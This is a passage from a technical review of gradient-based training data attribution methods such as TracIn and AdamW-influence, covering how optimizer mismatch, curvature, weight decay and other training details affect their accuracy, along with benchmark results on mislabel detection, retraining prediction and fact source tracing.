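The formulas above follow SGD's updates, so using them for a model trained with AdamW is another optimizer mismatch. To measure how much this matters, Deng and colleagues divide the error of an attribution score into three kinds. *Config-level* error comes from a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, such as one for the wrong optimizer. *Algorithm-level* error comes from approximations, mainly the first-order expansion. *System-level* error comes from rounding and from hardware that gives slightly different results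 between runs, which also affects actual retraining. They found system-level error to be relatively small.

An engineer can take the minibatches and learning rates from the training log, which leaves the optimizer as the main config-level problem. Deng and colleagues address it with *AdamW-influence*. Removing $z$ at step $t$ changes the minibatch gradient $G_t$ by $-g_t(z)/b$, and this affects both of Adam's running averages:

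$$\Delta m_t=-(1-\beta_1)\,\frac{g_t(z)}{b},\qquad \Delta v_t=-2(1-\beta_2)\,G_t\,\frac{g_t(z)}{b}.$$

(The second product applies to each parameter separately. The factor of 2 comes from differentiating $G_t^2$.) At each later step, the displacement $d_s$ changes the minibatch gradient by $H_sd_s$, which again enters both averages:

$$\Delta m_s=\beta_1\Delta m_{s-1}+(1-\beta_1)H_sd_s,\qquad \Delta v_s=\beta_2\Delta v_{s-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,G_s\,(H_sd_s).$$

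The changes in $m$ and $v$ determine the change in Adam's update, and therefore the next displacement:

$$d_{s+1}=(1-\eta_s\lambda)\,d_s-\eta_s\,\Delta\!\left(\frac{\hat m_s}{\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. The per-step Adam scores in the previous section freeze $\hat v$. Here it can respond, so removing an unusually large gradient also makes the following steps a little longer.

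Following three vectors instead of one triples the memory for the main matrix and the computation at each step. For larger models, Deng and colleagues keep random subsets of the gradient entries and average the scores over several subsets. dattri-LLM also offers the option to keep random subsets of the entries.

They trained four kinds of model with AdamW and compared both scores with measured TSLOO effects. The table gives Spearman correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

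| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
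| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

This comparison uses SGD-influence as its baseline and doesn't test TracIn. SGD-influence already includes the effect of later steps, so the table shows how much unrolling improves when it follows the optimizer used in training.

The optimizer seems to cause the difference. When Deng and colleagues trained the convolutional network with SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the result reversed, with a correlation of 0.808 for SGD-influence and 0.036 for AdamW-influence.

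### Errors that grow with the learning rate and the remaining steps

Influence estimates that match the optimizer still become inaccurate at higher learning rates. For the convolutional network at $10^{-3}$, a common learning rate for Adam, AdamW-influence does six times better than SGD-influence, but its correlation of 0.090 is still close to useless. For the fully connected network, the correlation falls from 0.948 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ to 0.043 at $10^{-2}$.

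Each step linearises the update around the original run, and the resulting errors accumulate until the end of training. A larger learning rate makes the error at each step larger. Scores for examples from the last few steps ranked the members of a minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues examined. Scores for examples from earlier steps were worse.

The correlation was also lower in longer runs. Doubling the number of GPT-2 training passages from 512 to 1,024, each 256 tokens long, lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96. The correlation dropped from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$.

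Existing theory doesn't establish how large this error can get. Hara and colleagues' bound for neural networks grows exponentially with the square root of the number of training steps. Wang and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps, but they assumed that the learning rate and the curvature both shrink steadily during training.

All four models in the table trained for fewer than 100 steps, so the results are weak evidence about runs of many thousands. The best correlations also come from runs in which the parameters barely moved. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 78 steps at $10^{-5}$ move it by less than about 0.001. Later steps can do little to change an example's effect in such a run, so a score that ignored them might have done nearly as well.

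Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each training example without retraining. The estimate grows with the learning rate and with the square of the displacement. In tests on the two MNIST networks, its rank correlation with the actual error in the displacement was between 0.83 and 0.89, so an engineer could use it to identify which scores not to trust.

### Looking a few steps ahead

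If the errors grow with the number of steps ahead, a score for an example's effect a few steps later may be more useful than one for its effect at the end of training. Deng and colleagues tried this for choosing data during training. At each step, their method draws a batch of candidates, estimates how much each would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trains on the best ones. Setting $K=0$ gives a one-step score, and setting $K$ to the number of remaining steps covers the rest of the run.

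On MNIST, the best of the four values of $K$ they tried was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. The best $K$ rose as the learning rate fell, as the error analysis predicts. But 25 was the largest value tested, so the best $K$ at $10^{-4}$ may be higher. The smallest was 2, so this comparison doesn't show whether looking ahead beats the one-step score.

In all four of Deng and colleagues' settings, choosing data during training with a small or moderate $K$ matched or beat choosing it afterwards with full-length scores. They attribute this to the shorter horizon, but selection during training can also adapt to the current model, while the other approach picks the data once and then restarts training.

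Only one of these selection tests includes TracIn. In that test, Llama 3.2-1B was trained on half or four fifths of the candidates from an instruction dataset. The table gives the model's perplexity on questions in several languages after full fine-tuning. Perplexity measures loss, so lower is better.

| How the data was chosen | Half kept | Four fifths kept |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, after a complete run | 2.152 | 2.175 |
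| SGD-influence, during training | 2.029 | 2.055 |
| AdamW-influence, after a complete run | 1.957 | 1.939 |
| AdamW-influence, during training | 1.886 | 1.933 |

TracIn also came last with LoRA. AdamW-influence, unlike TracIn, accounts for later training steps and uses the right optimizer, so we can't attribute the gap between them to either difference alone. A version of SGD-influence that scored the data after a complete run would have separated the two effects, but Deng and colleagues didn't include one.

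## Large steps, shared batches and other features of real training

Per-step TracIn describes a run that takes small steps and moves the parameters only along the gradients of individual examples. Real runs take larger steps, even with plain SGD, and often include weight decay, gradient clipping or random changes to the data.

### When curvature cancels the gain

Consider full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the average gradient $g$ of the whole training set. If we keep the second-order term, the training loss falls in one step by about

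$$\eta\,\|g\|^2-\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,g^{\top}Hg,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. If $g$ points along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, then $g^{\top}Hg=\lambda\|g\|^2$ and the fall is

$$\eta\,\|g\|^2\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

The first-order score is the part before the bracket. The actual fall in loss is 95% of that score when the curvature is $0.1/\eta$, half of it at $1/\eta$, and zero at $2/\eta$.

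The one-parameter model with loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ has a curvature of 1, so it reaches this limit at a learning rate of 2. The first step takes $w$ from 0 to 2 and the second takes it back to 0, and the loss is 0.5 at both points. The training and test gradients both change sign at every step, so their product stays positive and each step has a first-order score of 2. After ten steps the scores add up to 20, although the loss hasn't changed.

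### The edge of stability

This would be a minor worry if training normally stayed well below the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that it doesn't. They tracked the *sharpness*, which is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction. In full-batch training it tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$, and then stayed at or just above that value. They saw this in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer. (Momentum moves the limit, to $3.8/\eta$ for the usual setting of 0.9.)

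The limit is the point at which gradient descent becomes unstable on a quadratic loss. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, which drops below −1 once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, so the parameters overshoot the minimum by more each time. Real networks start to oscillate this way but don't diverge. Their training loss fluctuates from step to step but still falls over longer periods. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function that behaves the same way and proved why its sharpness ends up close to $2/\eta$.

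When steps are large, training can oscillate along the sharpest directions of the loss, and TracIn adds to its influence scores with each oscillation. The scores increase most for examples whose gradients point along those directions, so the ranking of examples can change as well as the total.

Lowering the learning rate has only a partial benefit, because it makes the error of any given step smaller but also raises the limit on sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate by a third in the middle of a run, the sharpness began to climb at once and stopped only at the new limit. Staying below the limit for a whole run is possible but slow. For one standard CIFAR-10 network, they calculated that it would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at an ordinary learning rate.

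The picture is less clear for minibatches, because the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) argues that the relevant quantity is *batch sharpness*, the curvature of a minibatch's own loss along its own gradient, and shows that SGD becomes unstable once this passes $2/\eta$. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a batch sharpness of about 183 for minibatches of 100, where $2/\eta$ was 200. According to the formula above, a step at that curvature lowers the loss on its own minibatch by only about 9% of the first-order prediction. (The ordinary sharpness in that run was also about 200, so the run doesn't do much to separate the two quantities.)

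Self-influence scores should be the least accurate, because they measure the effect of a training step on an example used in that step. A test example outside the minibatch may have only a small gradient along the sharp directions, in which case the first-order score can be quite accurate. This may partly explain the correlation of 0.978 on MNIST.

### Measuring the gap

Loss Change Allocation, a method from Lan and colleagues, gives the most direct measurements of the gap between first-order sums and the actual change in loss. When they trained a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum, the first-order sum was nearly 13 times the actual fall in training loss, although the average error per step was only 0.01. The method multiplies the gradient by the distance the parameters moved, and the runs used no weight decay or data augmentation, so the gap has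 to come from curvature.

The same network also oscillated a great deal. On average, each parameter reversed direction every 6.7 steps.

Lan and colleagues split the loss change by layer in ten runs of this ResNet and found that the last layer's movements consistently *raised* the training loss overall, while the middle layers' movements lowered it. They suspect that the last layer lags behind the others as all the layers oscillate, and it began to lower the loss when they gave it less momentum. Scoring only the last layer saves compute, and Garima and colleagues did this with a deeper ResNet for their CIFAR-10 scores. Such scores may still rank examples well, but they don't show how much of the total fall in loss an example caused.

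The small errors that Wang, Mittal and colleagues report for GPT-2 are less reassuring than they look. They trained the model with AdamW but defined the loss change they tested as the effect of a plain SGD step. AdamW moves each parameter by up to roughly the learning rate, while SGD moves it by the learning rate times a gradient entry, which is usually far below 1. The real steps were therefore probably much longer than the tested ones, and curvature matters more over longer steps. The average errors also exclude 20% of the measurements as outliers, to avoid dividing by loss changes close to zero.

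Lan and colleagues' remedy of averaging the gradient along each step also works for training examples. An example's share of a step becomes

$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,g_t(z)\cdot\tfrac16\big[g'_{\text{start}}+4g'_{\text{middle}}+g'_{\text{end}}\big],$$

where the three $g'$ are test gradients at the start, middle and end of the step. In the jump from $w=0$ to $w=2$, these are −1, 0 and 1, so the score is correctly zero. The extra work is confined to the test examples, since the training gradients stay the same. But the program has to know where the step ended before it can compute the scores, so it has to keep the training gradients, or the activations and errors behind them, a little longer.

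### Two copies in one minibatch

Curvature also makes the effect of one example depend on the others in its minibatch. Suppose two copies of an example share a minibatch in the one-parameter model, at $w=0$ and a learning rate of 1. Each copy contributes half of the update, which moves $w$ to 1 and reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0. Per-step TracIn gives each copy a score of 0.5, so their total of 1 is twice the actual reduction in loss.

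Either copy's half of the update would lower the loss by 0.375 on its own, but by only 0.125 if the other half had already been applied. The Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25. In-Run Data Shapley's second-order term subtracts 0.25 from each first-order score, which gives exactly this value.

Computing the term requires the product of the test loss's Hessian and the minibatch's summed gradient. This vector is the same for every example in the minibatch, so one extra round of backpropagation is enough.

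The second-order correction sums over the minibatch, so it can divide credit among similar copies only when they appear in the same minibatch. Wang, Mittal and colleagues say it divides credit among similar copies in the training set, but two given images out of 50,000 land in the same minibatch of 1,000 only about 2% of the time.

That may be why the correction made so little difference in their experiments. In one, they had GPT-4 write new texts on topics similar to those of training passages, then checked where the original passages ranked among about 320,000. The average rank was 145.6 with first-order scores and 141.6 with second-order scores. For heavily reworded versions of the passages, the averages were 32.3 and 32. The second-order scores were somewhat better at finding Wikipedia passages for a Wikipedia text and slightly worse at finding code for a code text. Since second-order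 scoring roughly doubles the training time, first-order scores seem the better choice for small minibatches like the 16-passage ones used here.

### Simulating the run instead of adding up scores

Another way to handle redundant examples is to give up on a single score for each. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, predict the test loss after every step of a run from the examples the run uses:

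$$L_t=\alpha_t\,L_{t-1}+\beta_t.$$

Each training example has two numbers, one added to $\alpha_t$ and the other to $\beta_t$ whenever the example is in the minibatch. If two examples each halve a loss that starts at 100, the first lowers it by 50 and the second by 25. Swapping their order swaps these effects, which a fixed score per example can't represent.

Guu and colleagues estimate these numbers by regression on the recorded losses of past runs. If they fix $\alpha_t$ at 1, the model reduces to ideal TracIn, averaged over an example's visits. Because an example shares minibatches with different examples across steps and runs, the regression can also estimate its average contribution without having to divide each minibatch's exact loss change among its examples.

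They tested this by fine-tuning T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 64 examples at a time from a pool of 100. They fitted the simulators on 20 runs and predicted 10 new ones. The table gives the results for choosing the more plausible continuation of a sentence (COPA) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

| Method | COPA, squared error | COPA, rank correlation | RTE, squared error | RTE, rank correlation |
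|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| TracInCP, every step | 5.79 | 0.47 | 3.73 | 0.03 |
| Additive only (ideal TracIn) | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Full simulator | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The rank correlation compares the predicted and actual final losses of different *test* examples, so it doesn't show whether a method ranks training examples correctly.

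Replacing gradient estimates with measured loss changes helped a lot, and allowing effects to multiply helped further. Guu and colleagues attribute the first improvement to errors in the gradient approximation. Some of that improvement may come from an optimizer mismatch, since TracInCP used the formula for plain SGD, and they note that fine-tuning usually relies on Adam or a similar optimizer. They did rescale TracInCP's predictions by the best possible factor, chosen using the true losses.

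The simulator doesn't account for redundancy between training examples. If it estimates that an example halves the loss, it applies that halving whether earlier steps trained on copies of the example or on unrelated ones. It also needs repeated training runs and a separate regression for each test example, so it suits small fine-tuning jobs better than pretraining.

### Weight decay and gradient clipping

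If $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the weight decay, each step also moves the parameters by $-\eta\lambda w$. To first order, this lowers the test loss by

$$\eta\lambda\,w\cdot g_t(z'),$$

or raises it if the expression is negative.

The scores leave out the decay term, and the error can grow large late in training. With the learning rate and decay strength both at 0.1, the one-parameter model settles at $w=0.909$, where the data's pull towards 1 balances the decay's pull towards 0. The loss has stopped changing, but the training gradient isn't zero, so every further step adds 0.00083 to the scores. A thousand such steps add 0.83, more than the whole fall in loss during training. This is easy to fix by having the program compute the decay term for each test example and report it separately.

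Gradient clipping limits the length of a minibatch's gradient $G_t$ to a maximum $c$, so that one strange minibatch can't throw the model off course. Each example's share of an SGD step then becomes

$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c}{\|G_t\|}\Big)\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

The extra factor from clipping depends on the rest of the minibatch. If two examples have gradients of 1 and 7 for a single parameter, their average is 4, and clipping at 1 cuts both contributions to a quarter. If both gradients had been 1, clipping would have changed nothing, and the first example would have contributed four times as much.

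Multiplying by the clipping factor corrects the score, but checkpoints don't contain this factor, so the training program must have recorded it at every step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues scored a GPT-2 run that used a weight decay of 0.1 and gradient clipping at 1, but their formula includes neither. Clipping matters less under Adam if the factor stays about the same from step to step, because Adam divides gradients by their typical size.

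### Batch normalisation, dropout and augmentation

Garima and colleagues expected the practical form of TracInCP to stay the same under other variations in training. This works only if each training example has its own gradient that a program can recompute later.

Batch normalisation breaks this condition, because an example's gradient depends on the other examples in its minibatch. In a minibatch of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns activations of 1 and 3 into −1 and 1, and does the same to 1 and 5. Processing one example at a time doesn't solve this, because in a fully connected layer each activation is then its own mean, and subtracting it leaves zero for every example.

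The usual solution is to switch the network to evaluation mode, which replaces the minibatch's statistics with running averages stored in the checkpoint. Each example then has a gradient that doesn't depend on the rest of the minibatch, though it isn't the gradient used in training. Most language models avoid the problem because they normalise each token separately.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen activations at each step, and weights attached to a switched-off unit get no gradient from that example. Augmentation changes the example. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction and mirrors it half the time, which gives 162 versions. The gradient of the stored image is the gradient of only one of them.

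In-run attribution handles both because it uses the gradients from the actual step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues point out that their per-step game can include the dropout pattern used in that step. For scores from checkpoints, an engineer can average an example's gradient over several random patterns or versions. Using ten versions requires ten times as many training gradients, and the average describes the example's typical contribution rather than its contribution in this run. The average approximates the actual contribution better for an image that the run used 270 times than for a document it used once.

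### How much scores change between seeds

There is little direct evidence on how much scores change between random seeds, and it comes from methods related to TracInCP rather than TracInCP itself.

*f-INE* (2025) proposes an influence score designed to be stable under training randomness and compares it with LESS. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of an example's score divided by its mean was on average 64% lower for the new method than for LESS. This ratio exaggerates instability for examples with scores near zero, whose order hardly matters.

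Self-influence may vary much less between runs. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), self-influence rankings of a sentiment classifier's training examples had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 across three seeds. Those scores came from influence functions rather than TracIn. Self-influence is probably easier to reproduce, because examples that are unusual or mislabelled in one run tend to be so in the next.

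Seed variation matters most for claims about the data, such as that a certain source helps with mathematics. Such claims are safer when based on scores averaged over several runs.

### Checking the scores of a particular run

An engineer can find out how much these problems matter in a given run without retraining the model on other data:

1. Compare the summed scores with the real fall in loss between two checkpoints, for several test examples. The total over all training examples needs only the average training gradient $\bar g$, because it equals $\sum_t\eta_t$ times $\bar g\cdot g(z')$. Look at the ratio of the two numbers as well as their correlation.
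2. If they disagree, restart training from a checkpoint for a few hundred steps and save the parameters before and after each one. For each step, compute $-\Delta\cdot g_t(z')$, where $\Delta$ is the actual movement of the parameters.
3. Compare this number with the sum of the minibatch's scores. A difference means that the scoring formula doesn't match the update, perhaps because of the optimizer, weight decay, clipping or dropout.
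4. Compare the same number with the real fall in loss. A difference here comes from curvature, and averaging the test gradient along the step should remove most of it.
5. If the conclusions are about the data, repeat the run with another seed. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) measures the stability of self-influence by the overlap between the top 10% of two rankings, alongside Spearman correlation, because people usually care only about the highest scores.

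In the run with weight decay, for example, the parameters have stopped moving, so $-\Delta\cdot g_t(z')$ and the change in loss are both zero. The scores still add up to 0.00083 per step, so the third check fails and the fourth passes. In the run that jumps between 0 and 2, the scores match $-\Delta\cdot g_t(z')$ exactly, at 2 per step, but the loss doesn't fall, which suggests that curvature causes the mismatch.

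## How the scores fare in tests

Researchers test attribution scores on problems whose answers they can check, because they can't look up the true influence of a training example. They plant wrong labels and use the scores to find them, retrain models on part of the data, train on the examples that score highest, or look for the documents from which a model learned a fact.

### Finding wrong labels

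The main experiment in the TracIn paper is the search for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, mentioned in the section on checkpoints. Garima and colleagues used a ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers. Changing 10% of the training labels to plausible wrong ones lowered its test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They assumed that a person would check the labels in order of self-influence, starting with the highest.

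The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The top 20% contained less than half of them when the ranking came from influence functions or from representer points, a method that writes a prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples. Checking the top 10,000 images in TracIn's ranking would therefore find over 4,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in 10,000 images chosen at random. Correcting the labels TracIn found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods.

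TracIn also did better on MNIST, where the researchers could use the gradients of all the weights. On CIFAR-10 they used only the last layer, because influence functions need the Hessian, and computing it for the whole network would have taken too much compute. On MNIST, influence functions needed a randomised estimator that sometimes failed to converge and gave noisy scores, so the estimator may explain some of TracIn's lead.

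### What self-influence picks up

The restriction to the last layer makes the CIFAR-10 result easier to interpret. If $a$ is the vector of inputs to that layer, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ a vector with 1 at the given label and 0 elsewhere, self-influence at one checkpoint is the learning rate times

$$\|a\|^2\,\|p-y\|^2.$$

The second factor measures how far the prediction is from the given label. Suppose that early in training, the network assigns a mislabelled image a probability of 0.9 for its true class and 0.1 for its wrong label. The factor is then 1.62. For a correctly labelled image with 0.9 on its label and 0.1 on one other class, the factor is 0.02. By the end of training, the network may assign each image's given label a probability of 0.99. The factor is then 0.0002 for both images, so it no longer distinguishes them.

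Much of TracIn's lead probably comes from also using checkpoints saved before the network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. The other two methods used only the finished network, which had already fitted them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using earlier checkpoints, but weaker evidence for using gradient dot products. The comparison didn't include ranking the images by their average loss over the same nine checkpoints, which might have worked nearly as well.

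At a single checkpoint, self-influence only measures gradient length, as *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out. It still beat ranking by loss in Nautival's test, but correcting for curvature made it slightly worse.

Later tests give a less one-sided picture than the original:

- *f-INE* describes a test on MNIST with 20% of the labels changed at random. TracIn was level with the paper's own method, which beat influence functions by about 4% and TRAK, a method that corrects projected gradients for curvature, by about 14%.
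- *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) reports that TracIn beat a rival score on CIFAR-100 but lost to it on FashionMNIST, both with 20% wrong labels. The TracIn scores started at epoch 20, and the paper suggests that the network had already memorised some wrong labels on the easier dataset by then.
- *Integrated Influence* (2025) compares several attribution methods on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels flipped. All of them did about equally well.
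- Li and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in a 50,000-image part of ImageNet. TracIn put a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one only 54% of the time with a ResNet-18 and 71% with a vision transformer. TRAK managed 60% and 80%.

The last result is far below the original one. Finding 80% of the errors in the top 20% corresponds to at least 83% on the same measure, even if the order within the top 20% and within the rest is random. The setups differ in several ways. In particular, Li and colleagues used only the final checkpoint, where memorised labels are hardest to find, and normalised the self-influence scores, which may have removed some of the signal in gradient length.

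The search for wrong labels tests only self-influence, which compares each example with itself. Even a perfect result would provide almost no evidence about the scores between different examples, which are the ones people usually want from TracIn. A method that computed self-influence correctly but gave every pair of different examples a random score would find just as many wrong labels, and would be useless for explaining a prediction.

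### Predicting what retrained models do

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with TRAK, tests a training example's influence on other examples. Researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, often half of it each. For one test example, they add up the attribution scores in each subset and check whether the subsets with the highest sums produced the models that do best on that example.

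Suppose there are four training examples, A, B, C and D, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, and four subsets of two.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Fall in test loss when trained on the subset |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1.1 |
| A and C | 3 | 1.3 |
| B and D | −1 | 0.4 |
| C and D | −2 | 0.2 |

The scores rank the subsets correctly except for swapping the first two, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. This is the LDS for this test example, and researchers average it over many test examples. The ranking can be wrong even if the estimate for each training example is good. If B is nearly a copy of A, having both helps little more than having A alone, but adding their separate scores can't account for this overlap.

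Li and colleagues computed the LDS of several methods using 100 subsets for classifiers and language models, and 64 for image generators. The table's last column is for a variant they propose, which multiplies each layer's part of the dot product by a learned weight.

| Model and data | TracIn | TRAK | TracIn with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet subset | 0.114 | 0.169 | 0.239 |
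| Vision transformer, ImageNet subset | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
| GPT-2 small, WikiText-103 | 0.063 | 0.127 | 0.092 |
| Stable Diffusion, ArtBench-2 (paintings) | 0.176 | 0.184 | 0.220 |
| Small diffusion model, CIFAR-2 (cars and horses) | 0.014 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

TracIn scores lower than TRAK in every row, though only slightly lower on the paintings. EK-FAC, an approximation to influence functions, scored higher than both on GPT-2 small, at 0.151, and a method designed for diffusion models scored higher than both on the paintings, at 0.305.

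But these scores also come from the final checkpoint alone, which isn't how TracIn's inventors recommend computing them. The diffusion models were trained with AdamW, so the formula doesn't match the optimizer in those rows. The figures fairly test what many people run under the name TracIn, but they are a poor guide to how well TracInCP could do with well-chosen checkpoints.

Some of the gap between TracIn and TRAK seems easy to close by learning how much weight to give each layer. Li and colleagues learned these weights without retraining any models, by favouring the layers that made a method's top-ranked examples stand out from the rest. On the ResNet, the weights doubled TracIn's LDS and brought it level with TRAK using weights learned the same way (0.233). Much of TRAK's advantage there may therefore come from how it weights the layers. On GPT-2 small, the weights helped less, and TracIn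 still scored below TRAK.

LDS values from different setups can't be compared. On Nautival's small transformer, the LDS of plain dot products was more than nine times the figure for GPT-2 small. Models retrained on the same subset also differ by chance, which limits how well any scores can predict them. In Nautival's larger test, on a model with 160 million parameters, the best method reached 0.07, and the estimated ceiling was 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.32. A score of 0.063 could be poor or close to the best possible, and the only way to tell is to test other methods on the same retrained models.

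### Choosing training data

In tests of data selection, the result depends on how the scores are used as well as on the scores themselves. LESS comes with its own selection rule, but Nayak and colleagues studied the scores and the rule separately. They combined three ways of comparing a candidate with examples of the target task (LESS gradients, the model's hidden states, and a separate sentence encoder) with several selection rules, and trained Llama-2-7B on the selected data.

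First they kept the rule fixed and trained on 500 examples from each tenth of the pool, not just the closest one. With LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the closest tenth to the farthest on all five tasks. With the other two measures, distance predicted the loss poorly, and each had one task on which the farthest tenth gave the lowest loss.

For selections of 500 to 10,000 examples, LESS gradients always gave the lowest loss on the target examples. This is the best evidence in this section that gradient similarity measures what TracIn claims it does, because TracIn's claim is about loss. The evidence for better task performance is weaker, since LESS gradients gave the best benchmark results on only three of the five tasks. Hidden states did better on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and random selection did about as well on a programming task once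 the selections were large.

The next test used the same LESS gradients with different selection rules. The original rule, which ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any target example, did worse than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. Suppose the best matches for one target example have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while those for another have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If three candidates are selected, the original rule chooses only matches for the first. A round-robin rule, which selects the best remaining match for each target example in turn, gives the second example one of the three places. Round-robin worked best for small selections, but rules that match the selection as a whole to the target examples did better for larger ones.

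These results did not hold in every setting. With a different pool of candidates, hidden states and the sentence encoder matched or beat LESS on the benchmarks, although LESS still predicted the loss. With some newer models, further training on even the best selection brought no improvement. Random selection also came closer to the other methods as the selections grew, as expected, because the choice can matter less when a selection includes more of the pool.

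Selection during training fits the TracIn formula more closely, because each score only has to be right for the next step. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions and, at each step, dropped the half of the minibatch whose gradients had the lowest dot products with those of a target task, summarising chat conversations. Perplexity on the target task ended at 5.11 when they ranked the examples separately for each layer, and at 6.31 when they trained on everything. Ranking once for all layers helped less. They didn't test dropping a random half, so the scores may not account for all of the improvement. The model trained on everything was overfitting to data unrelated to the target, and smaller minibatches might also have changed that.

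### Finding the source of a fact

Attribution scores do worst when the goal is to find the documents that state a fact. *DATE-LM* (2025), a collection of attribution tests for language models, includes a search for the sources of 285 facts. Each fact has ten supporting texts in a training set of 6,708. The table shows the share of these supporting texts that ranked in the top 50 for Pythia-1B.

| Method | Share of sources in the top 50 |
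|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.780 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.226 |
| LESS | 0.174 |
| EK-FAC | 0.132 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.113 |

The dot product did better than a random list, which would contain less than 1% of the sources, so the gradients carry some information. But a word search, which doesn't use the model, found seven times as many sources as the dot product.

A text that states a fact isn't necessarily where the model learned it. Pythia-1B may have learned many of these facts in pretraining, in which case it learned little from the listed texts. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing the facts, so that the model could learn them only from the fine-tuning documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on documents about made-up functions that always return the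 same value and made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They then asked about each fact in a format that none of its documents used.

Most gradient methods still performed poorly. With 50 functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. TracIn and the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well on both tasks because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own vocabulary.

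Yu and colleagues traced the failure to individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the document's gradient averages them with all the others. The loss function makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The factor $1-p$ gives almost no weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, and after training these include the tokens that state the fact. The factor is 0.01 for a token predicted with probability $p=0.99$, but 0.5, fifty times as large, for an unpredictable object name with $p=0.5$.

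They removed the factor by using the negative log-odds as the loss, and averaged only the scores of each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. On a model trained with 50 documents per function, the gradient dot product's recall was 0.01 originally, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with the new loss alone, and 1.00 with both. A version of TracIn that scores each token separately also became nearly perfect on the functions.

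The new score no longer measures the effect of a training step, because it uses a different loss from the cross-entropy the model was trained on. Under cross-entropy, a token with a probability of 0.99 contributed almost nothing to a step taken at that point, but it contributed much more earlier, when the model didn't yet know the fact. Changing the loss may therefore partly make up for measuring gradients too late, which is a weakness of TracInCP for quickly learned examples. Computing scores at every step would test this.

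The change also helped in a retraining test, so it does more than improve word search. Yu and colleagues took an existing collection of real facts, removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts dropped. When they removed the most documents, changing the loss and choosing the top tokens together increased the drop from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Nearly all of this increase came from the loss.

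This benchmark may count some correct attributions as failures. As with the identical copies in earlier sections, a faithful step-by-step score may give most of the credit to the first few of 50 documents that state a fact, which would lower recall. In some tests, Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents that have the format of the test question but are about an irrelevant function. Training on these could lower the loss on the question by teaching the format, which would make them proponents even though they don't contain the answer.

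### Why the tests disagree

Li and colleagues ran two tests on the same GPT-2 model, and a different attribution method did best on each. One test was the LDS. For the other, the *tail-patch* score, they took the 128 top-ranked training texts for each test text, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much more probable the test text became.

| Method | LDS | Tail-patch score |
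|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 5.54 |
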